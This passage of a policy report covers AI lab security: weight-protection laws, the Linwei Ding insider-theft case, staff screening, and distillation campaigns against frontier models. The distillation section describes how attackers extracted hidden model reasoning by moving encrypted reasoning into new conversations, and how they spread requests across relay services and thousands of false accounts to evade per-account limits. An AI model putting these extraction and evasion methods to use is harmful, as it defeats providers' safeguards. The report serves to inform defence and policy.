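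The section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, which was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubted that the department would give security much weight, because Secretary Hegseth had declared in a January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins". In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to update their procurement so that they could rapidly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Pressure to buy quickly makes it harder for these agencies to reject a supplier over security.

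The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 was not yet law on 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers. Section 234 of the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a pilot programme on automated tools for managing data security in AI systems. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the AI provisions in the versions before Congress in July concerned autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would push the Defense Department to expand its oversight of commercial models already in use, by having the Secretary of Defense create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026).

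### State laws that hold companies to their own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large frontier developers whether or not they sell to the government. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, including by insiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply while committing only to weak protections.

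SB 53 also does not require developers to report every theft of model weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A Chinese agency could copy a frontier model and use it for years without triggering that provision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier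 AI* (July 2026). These audits may let an outsider notice when a company is not doing what it said it would.

### The FRONTIER Act

A pending House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". That wording is close to California's, but the bill would go further by giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks, including the part on weights.

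The bill could create the first general federal security standard for AI laboratories, or it could change very little, because it does not say how strong the protection must be. An Under Secretary could demand defences against state attackers or only require companies to describe their existing defences in more detail.

The bill treats any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The developer would have to report such access to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. This would help the government learn of thefts that companies might otherwise keep quiet, but not of thefts they fail to notice.

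The bill would require large developers to have a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. For the very largest, a licensed outside body would also judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to address "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model helps to make a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. A theft that only saved a Chinese company the cost of training its own model would not fit the definition. The bill's security duty also leaves out algorithmic insights, which Section 1513 includes.

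Each violation of the reporting and security duties would carry a fine of up to $1 million per day. A company at the threshold for "large", $1 billion of AI spending over three years, spends about $900,000 a day on AI, so the maximum fine for one violation would roughly double its daily AI costs. For a company at the "very large" threshold of $10 billion over three years, the same fine would be about a ninth of its daily AI spending. Companies well above that threshold might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay a major release, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

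In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. One national rule would be simpler for companies, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls on the federal government to build on these three state laws. But if the Commerce Department set a weak minimum, states would have much less room to set a higher one.

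The bill has sponsors from both parties and went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add language on containing AI systems.

### Direct help from the government

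The government can also make security cheaper or better without ordering anyone to adopt it. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that national security agencies can already share threat intelligence with AI companies, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI should explore how to make the highest levels of security achievable. For example, a laboratory can decide what to fix first if it is warned that Chinese hackers are exploiting a flaw in a particular product. The most useful warnings may be the hardest to share, because they can reveal how American spies obtained the information.

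Legal risk is another obstacle. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one House bill would renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies and agencies that exchange threat intelligence. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examine the security of model weights. This audit would be useful before anyone writes detailed rules, because there is little public evidence on laboratory security.

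Antitrust law may also discourage competitors from cooperating. In June 2026 Representative Latta proposed an exemption for sharing information about AI security risks, in the House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would also have allowed companies to coordinate strategies that reduce such risks through delay. This would address the race between laboratories, because a laboratory willing to slow down for security if its rivals did the same may now fear that such an agreement is illegal. Companies could use a security agreement as cover for ordinary collusion, which is presumably why the text limits the exemption to good-faith exchanges made exclusively for security.

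Test attacks are probably the most valuable help the government can offer laboratories. Few private firms can imitate a state intelligence agency, and a laboratory that has not faced a realistic attack is largely guessing when it claims to have reached SL4. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already test defence contractors for free, and Mitch and colleagues suggested extending this to AI developers. A company might hesitate because the tests would reveal its weaknesses to an intelligence agency. The agencies also need their best hackers for other work.

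The government could pay for the buildings, which are the most expensive part. Under Nevo's proposal for government-owned SL5 facilities, companies would not have to build their own. In the earlier illustration, the company gained $100 million from a programme that cost $300 million, so a subsidy of a little over $200 million would persuade it, and the country would still gain far more than it spent. However, the government does not know how much a company would have spent anyway, and a company asking for a subsidy has good reason not to disclose this.

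### Small developers and ageing rules

Security rules tend to favour big companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. In defence contracting, many firms with fewer than 50 employees describe the cybersecurity requirements as a barrier to entry, and some have given up defence work. Small firms have to pay for system upgrades, assessments and training year after year, often without a security team of their own. The government's free counselling and training help somewhat but do not pay for the upgrades.

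Section 1513 could have this effect on small AI suppliers, because it does not exempt them. It does direct the Pentagon to tailor the requirements to the technology and the contractor's role, so a start-up with a minor product should not face the rules for a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties, by contrast, apply only to developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years and $50 million of revenue. Few developers that large could plausibly say they cannot afford a security team. A smaller company that trains a frontier model would still have to report a theft, but the bill would not require it to prevent one, and thieves might well target such companies first.

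Outdated rules are a bigger concern in AI than in the chemical industry. A detailed list of required products and settings is easy to audit, but it may soon be out of date, and it encourages companies to satisfy the list rather than improve their security. A goal such as keeping state hackers away from model weights lasts longer, but the regulator needs experts who can tell whether a company has met it. Mitch and colleagues would combine the two, with fixed rules for the basics and goals for the harder defences. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the framework rules every year, which would help prevent a repeat of the chemical programme's decade of neglect.

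The bill's rule for which models it covers is less well designed. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and lets the Under Secretary raise that number but not lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then in two years developers could match a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today with an eighth as many. Theft of the new model would be just as dangerous, but the bill would not cover its weights. The most advanced models would probably stay above the threshold, since companies keep using more compute to train them.

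## Screening and monitoring staff at AI laboratories

Even a very secure laboratory has to let some employees see its secrets, and any of them could pass those secrets on. Tromblay considers insiders the most damaging route for Chinese espionage. Some insiders take files with them to a new job, some stay and pass on information over time, and others give outside spies access.

Laboratories can screen staff more carefully or monitor more closely what they do with files, and the government can add licences and visa rules. The best-documented case of AI theft is a useful test of these measures because court records show what safeguards the company had and when it noticed the theft.

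### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that manages its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he took more than 1,000 files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied material from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's custom chips, the machines that use them and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

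Less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, for about $14,800 a month. He was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May he was running his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and in November he circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

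Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, after Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. Google discovered the main theft only around 29 December, three days after he resigned and nineteen months after the first upload. It searched his network history after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance on days when Ding was in China.

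The three weeks between the interview and the discovery gave Ding time to download the stolen files to his own computer. He did so less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, and therefore after signing the statement that he no longer had them.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. By then prosecutors had counted 1,255 documents and said 105 contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. A prosecutor told the jury the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reported. His lawyers described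 the documents as personal notes. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's economic espionage convictions but upheld the seven for theft. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, as economic espionage requires. The evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", Chhabria wrote in a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had finished the main series of uploads by then. Chhabria also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

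On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

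The case is strong evidence that an employee can carry AI secrets towards China for profit, but weak evidence that Beijing directs such thefts. The sentence was also lighter than in some comparable cases. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking self-driving car secrets from Google, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The department also announced that Chenguang Gong got 46 months for taking more than 3,600 files, some of them on technology for detecting missile launches. A prison term of under a year may not deter an engineer who expects to make a fortune.

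### What would have caught him earlier

Google had many of the usual controls. It limited access to the files to staff whose jobs related to them, logged file transfers, automatically restricted network access from China, banned competing outside work and told employees to report remote work from abroad. These controls produced the evidence used to convict Ding, but for a long time nobody connected the separate pieces.

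An alert on uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts would probably have had the best chance of catching him early, perhaps within days of the first upload. Turning notes into PDFs may get past software that looks for known files, but it doesn't hide their destination. Google may have found such uploads unusually hard to detect, since the destination was one of its own products and its staff presumably send a lot of innocent traffic there.

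Google might also have caught Ding by searching for undisclosed outside work. Rongshu's chief executive told investors in April 2023 that Ding was the company's chief technology officer, and Google eventually exposed him through a similar event. Google's disclosure rule failed because it relied on Ding to report himself.

Google could also have reviewed Ding's past uploads before accepting his statement on 8 December. That would have been too late to prevent the copying, but it might have stopped the download to his own computer. A background check when he was hired would probably have found nothing, because he took the first file three years later.

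### How the options work

| Measure | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Finds false identities, criminal records and money trouble | People who turn to theft later |
| Government clearance | Adds a deeper look at foreign ties and finances | Spies with a clean record; also excludes most foreign nationals |
| Access limited by role | Reduces what one person can take | People whose jobs require the secrets |
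| Monitoring of file transfers | Detects unusual copying | Memory, conversation and photographs of a screen |
| Travel and outside-work disclosure | Reveals conflicts of interest | People who lie |
| Deemed-export licence | Lets the government refuse a foreign national access to controlled technology | Citizens, green-card holders and uncontrolled ideas |
| Visa limits | Keep selected people out of the country | Citizens and people recruited after arrival |

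Nuclear power plants are the usual model for stronger background checks. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require plant operators to check the identity, work history, credit and criminal record of anyone who will have unescorted access to the protected area. Each person also undergoes a psychological assessment, and supervisors then watch for worrying changes in behaviour. Continued observation is useful because many insiders become a threat only after they have joined.

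Nevo proposed that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Pentagon's vetting agency design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. He cited the nuclear rules as a precedent and noted that the government might have to create exceptions to employment law. An AI company cannot copy the nuclear system by itself, partly because a federal statute gives nuclear operators access to FBI criminal records and no equivalent statute exists for AI laboratories.

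Security clearance investigators go further, looking at foreign relatives, debts and contacts. But agencies grant clearances for work with classified information, so a laboratory cannot request one just because an employee handles valuable commercial secrets. Agencies also generally reserve clearances for US citizens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included government-standard vetting only in their two highest levels of protection for research ideas.

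Limiting staff access by role, a form of compartmentalization, costs less than screening or monitoring and applies to everyone. A laboratory could combine it with screening, so that only the few hundred people who can access the model weights or the most valuable research secrets go through the strictest checks.

Deemed-export licensing depends on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese engineer on a work visa may need a licence to see controlled technology, but a green-card holder does not. Licensing also applies only to technology that BIS controls, and much AI research know-how is not on its list. When BIS introduced its advanced-chip controls in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement. Ending that exemption would give BIS a say over which foreign engineers could work on chip designs, but employers would have to keep each engineer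 away from the work while the application was pending.

### What employment law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by race or national origin. A laboratory therefore cannot reject a Chinese American applicant, or subject her to extra checks, because of her ancestry. The law makes an exception for jobs that carry a security requirement under a statute or executive order, one reason a government-designed screening system would be easier to defend legally than a company's own.

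The Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, most green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum against discrimination by citizenship status. Temporary visa holders do not have this protection. A company can generally decline to sponsor any visas, but declining only for Chinese applicants would invite a national-origin claim under Title VII. Export rules do not generally justify hiring only citizens. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-compliance checks had placed unnecessary demands on non-citizen workers.

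Employers have much more freedom to regulate conduct. They can usually monitor work devices if they give notice, and they can require staff to disclose outside jobs. They can also forbid employees to work for a competitor at the same time, as Google did. However, a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. In California, where many AI laboratories are based, employers cannot enforce an agreement that stops a researcher from joining a rival after leaving.

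### Why even a good screen flags mostly innocent people

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 staff, 5 of whom are spies. Its screening catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else, which would be very accurate for a loyalty test. It finds 4 spies and flags about 200 innocent people, so only about 1 in 50 of those flagged is a spy. The fifth spy passes and may attract less suspicion afterwards.

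Such a screen can still be useful as a first step. If investigators then applied a second test of the same accuracy, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, they would be left with about three spies and four innocent people. It is hard to find two tests whose errors are unrelated. Having relatives in China, for example, may raise suspicion in both, so both would flag the same innocent people. The laboratory also must not treat the first flag as proof, because firing everyone flagged would remove 50 good employees for each spy.

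Screening by nationality does much worse. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 staff come from China and, generously, that 4 of the 5 spies are among them. Flagging the whole group finds the same 4 spies but also flags 2,996 innocent people, about 15 times as many as the first screen flags. It would also encourage Chinese intelligence to recruit people outside that group. Gong, the engineer with the missile files, had both US and Chinese citizenship, so a check aimed at foreign nationals could have missed him.

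Monitoring employees' conduct can identify theft more accurately than screening for family ties to China, because many innocent employees have family there but very few upload hundreds of confidential design documents to a personal account, as former Google engineer Linwei Ding did. Monitoring also produces evidence specific enough for the laboratory to investigate and for the employee to answer.

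Monitoring runs every day, unlike a one-time background check, so its false alarms accumulate. In a workforce of 10,000, a system that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of staff each day would produce 200 false alarms daily. To keep the total at 200 over a year of 250 working days, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one person a day on average, or about 0.008 per cent of staff. A narrow rule about restricted files and personal accounts might achieve this, but a general search for "unusual behaviour" almost certainly would not, especially among researchers who work odd hours and often start new projects.

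Monitoring also misses people who do nothing unusual on a computer, such as someone acting under threat who may open only the files she needs for her job. Lohn told Congress's US-China commission that Beijing had used coercion as well as money to bring AI researchers to China, and cited Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to force people abroad to return. The campaign is known to put pressure on relatives. A check on family ties could show who is exposed to such pressure, but it would also flag thousands of people whom nobody has approached.

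Nevo proposes a clear procedure for employees to contact the government when they receive threats, with special protection for a few key people. The procedure depends on trust, because an engineer who fears she will lose her job or visa if she reports a threat against her parents has good reason to keep quiet.

### How much American AI depends on Chinese researchers

The think tank MacroPolo estimated the origins of leading AI researchers from papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Among researchers in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace or citizenship, and conference papers leave out people who do secret work at companies. Still, a policy that drove away a large share of the researchers educated in China would badly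 hurt American laboratories.

Most Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at one in 2025. CSET found that about 90 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in 2017. These numbers suggest that moderate scrutiny does not cause a mass departure. But they describe people who had already built careers in the United States, so they are of little use in judging how many students now decide not to come.

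### The record of the China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to focus on economic espionage and trade-secret theft. It soon also began prosecuting academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by late 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, though many cases were still pending.

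Several cases against academics under the Justice Department's China Initiative failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, who led its national-security division, said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but acknowledged that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China.

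That suspicion persisted in April 2025, when Chhabria said at a hearing that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The department did prosecute Levandowski for a similar theft from Google in which the beneficiary was an American rival, which partly answers that concern. Prosecutors charged Ding two years after the initiative ended, so the government evidently did not need it to pursue trade-secret thieves.

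Research suggests that the China Initiative did harm, though how much is uncertain. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many of those who had thought about leaving may not do so.

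Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions tracked scientists' moves through the affiliations on their papers. It reported that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The timing is consistent with an effect of the initiative, but the pandemic, tighter visas and growing Chinese research budgets affected the same years, and the study does not show how many scientists would have left anyway.

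Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, during the National Institutes of Health investigations that started in 2018. The output of scientists with collaborators in China fell behind that of the other group, particularly when measured by citations. Having this comparison group makes it less likely that a general trend explains the result, but the finding may not apply to AI companies, whose research does not depend on federal grants the way biology does.

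Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese researchers who had collaborated with Americans published lower-quality work after the China Initiative began, and that the effect was greater for more productive researchers. Supporters of stricter rules could reasonably count this as a success.

### Visa and research-security rules in 2025 and 2026

A May 2020 proclamation barred entry to the United States for many graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. But in August President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

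In September 2025 the president imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers, for an initial 12 months. The payment mostly affected people hired from abroad. A frontier laboratory can afford it for a leading researcher, but a start-up may not be able to. A separate rule, in effect since February 2026, gives higher-paid applicants better odds in the H-1B lottery, which should help AI companies. Neither measure involves checking whether an applicant is likely to steal secrets.

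Research-security rules are more closely targeted, but they are tied to federal funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded research projects, and since October 2025 the National Science Foundation has required senior researchers to complete security training before they apply for grants. These rules do not cover a private laboratory that takes no such grants, even if its secrets are worth far more than a university's.

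### Would stricter screening help or hurt?

Supporters of stricter screening argue that a single employee with access to weights or a new training method could give China something that took years to develop. Tromblay cites a 2019 report that 600 recruits of China's Thousand Talents Program worked for American companies, and says that Beijing has since hidden such recruitment under new names. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organisations to assist its spies, so a theft for a private Chinese company may eventually help the state. The nuclear industry shows that employers can vet everyone in a sensitive job and still recruit. If 87 of 100 leading researchers stayed through several years of suspicion, a fair and narrow check is unlikely to drive many away.

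Opponents point out that researchers who leave take years of experience with them, usually without breaking any law. In 1955 the United States made the mistake of deporting Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it had suspected of communist sympathies, who went on to lead China's missile programme. In the earlier example, if harsh treatment pushed 2 per cent of the 3,000 Chinese staff to move to China, 60 trained people would leave, compared with at most 4 spies caught. Lohn recommends more visas and a more welcoming climate for foreign researchers, partly to undercut Chinese recruitment.

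The arguments for and against screening are mostly about different policies. Screening is easiest to justify for a small number of jobs with exceptional access, with the same check for everyone who holds one. The strongest objections are to measures that treat a whole nationality as suspect, and the evidence from the China Initiative supports those objections. Nobody knows how many spies work at American laboratories. A rate much higher than 5 in 10,000 would justify more intrusive checks, but a nationality screen would still flag all 3,000 people, and investigators would still have to find the spies by looking at what each person had done.

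## Stopping the copying of models through their outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. This lets a competitor copy part of a model's ability without recruiting an employee or breaking into a computer. AI companies routinely distil their own models, mostly to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. The dispute with China is about distilling another company's model in violation of that company's terms, often through fake accounts.

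### How distillation works

A developer starts with prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the teacher model through the API, collects the answers and discards the bad ones, which is fairly easy with code because the developer can run it. It then trains the student model to reproduce the remaining answers. The next step is usually reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks by itself and training reinforces whatever led to success. The teacher can help here too, by generating tasks or grading the student's answers.

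The student model learns from examples of good work, and the most useful examples include the reasoning that the teacher model writes out before it answers. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of this reasoning, so distillers look for ways to make the model output it in full.

Copying a model through its outputs does not require a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes one such campaign. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), the operators moved encrypted reasoning that the model had returned in one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in readable text. They did not break any encryption or get into a database.

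The defences that protect weights do little to stop copying through outputs. A cap on outbound data, for instance, can't stop a public model from giving answers, because customers pay for those answers.

### The February 2026 disclosures

The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned lawmakers in a memo on 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and using disguised methods to get round OpenAI's defences. Google described an increase in distillation attacks on its models in the last quarter of 2025 but named no companies, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

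The most detailed account came on 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 false accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for more than 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total.

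The labs mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude mark answers against a scoring guide and asked it for censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

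Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly strong evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker evidence of what the laboratories did with the answers. Outsiders cannot check the logs. Anthropic also supports chip controls, so it has a political as well as a commercial interest in the accusation.

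### Why limits on single accounts fail

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from relay services, which hold large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. One relay network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month. An ordinary programmer might send that many in a morning. Some accounts surely sent far more than the average, but a limit of 1,000 exchanges a month would not have affected the typical one. A limit of 100 would have forced the distillers to use 160,000 accounts to do the same work in a month, but it would also have made Claude useless to many of Anthropic's paying customers.

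The campaign against OpenAI was spread even more thinly. At its peak, on 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning, or about four each, which is too few for any sensible limit on individual accounts to catch.

Providers therefore have to look for what the accounts have in common. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests, shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. It is unusual for hundreds of accounts to send tens of thousands of variations on an ordinary request, such as one for careful data analysis.

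### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

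According to the agencies, the firms go through relay services, known as "transfer stations", as well as cloud companies and resellers that strip out information about the user. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

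Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, so they cannot have helped to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek later published under the same names, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is too late even for the period they gave. The passage on DeepSeek does not explain the discrepancy, and it is unclear whether the agencies have since corrected it.

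The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are older than both DeepSeek models, so the error does not disprove the accusation. The error still matters because the agencies gave outsiders little else to check. Their list for Moonshot oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use.

The agencies also said that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and K3 was out by 21 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks to collect the data and train on it. That might be enough time for the last stages of training, but hardly enough to build the model.

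China rejected the advisory the next day. Its Commerce Ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry urged Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

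Beijing is right that the technique is normal, but its reply does not address the false accounts, which are the better ground for complaint. American laboratories are also in an awkward position because they trained their own models on internet material without asking most of the people who wrote it.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have both concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning and have tested how much that reasoning helps a student model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's Chinese account of Anthropic's October findings, says the company compared a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with one trained on summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes a similar experiment, in which two students began as the same model and learned from a teacher that did programming and defensive security work.

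| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults (Anthropic) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench, exploiting known flaws (OpenAI) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, security skills (OpenAI) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI's results raise security concerns as well as commercial ones. Although the teacher model did only permitted defensive work, training on its full reasoning made the student model better at exploiting software. A student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

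Training on full reasoning did not always give better results. The OpenAI scores in the table are for students that were allowed long reasoning. With a much smaller limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6 per cent for the student trained on full reasoning.

A more serious doubt is whether hiding the reasoning still works if the attacker keeps training the student model. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test defences too early, right after distillation, while a real attacker would then train the student with reinforcement learning. When they added that step, some defences that had looked effective failed. Data easily available from current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning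 did. OpenAI still found a gap after adding reinforcement learning to its own experiment, but it used only a little, and a well-funded laboratory could train for much longer.

The companies have made their models' full reasoning much harder to extract. OpenAI now ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if someone rewrites an earlier message. In its own tests, attacks aimed at the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimated that similar changes had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. These are large improvements, although companies can't measure extraction they don't detect.

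### Catching distillers and spoiling their data

Both companies also run classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for signs of distillation. When OpenAI links a group of accounts to a campaign, it closes them all at once. It closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their first attack.

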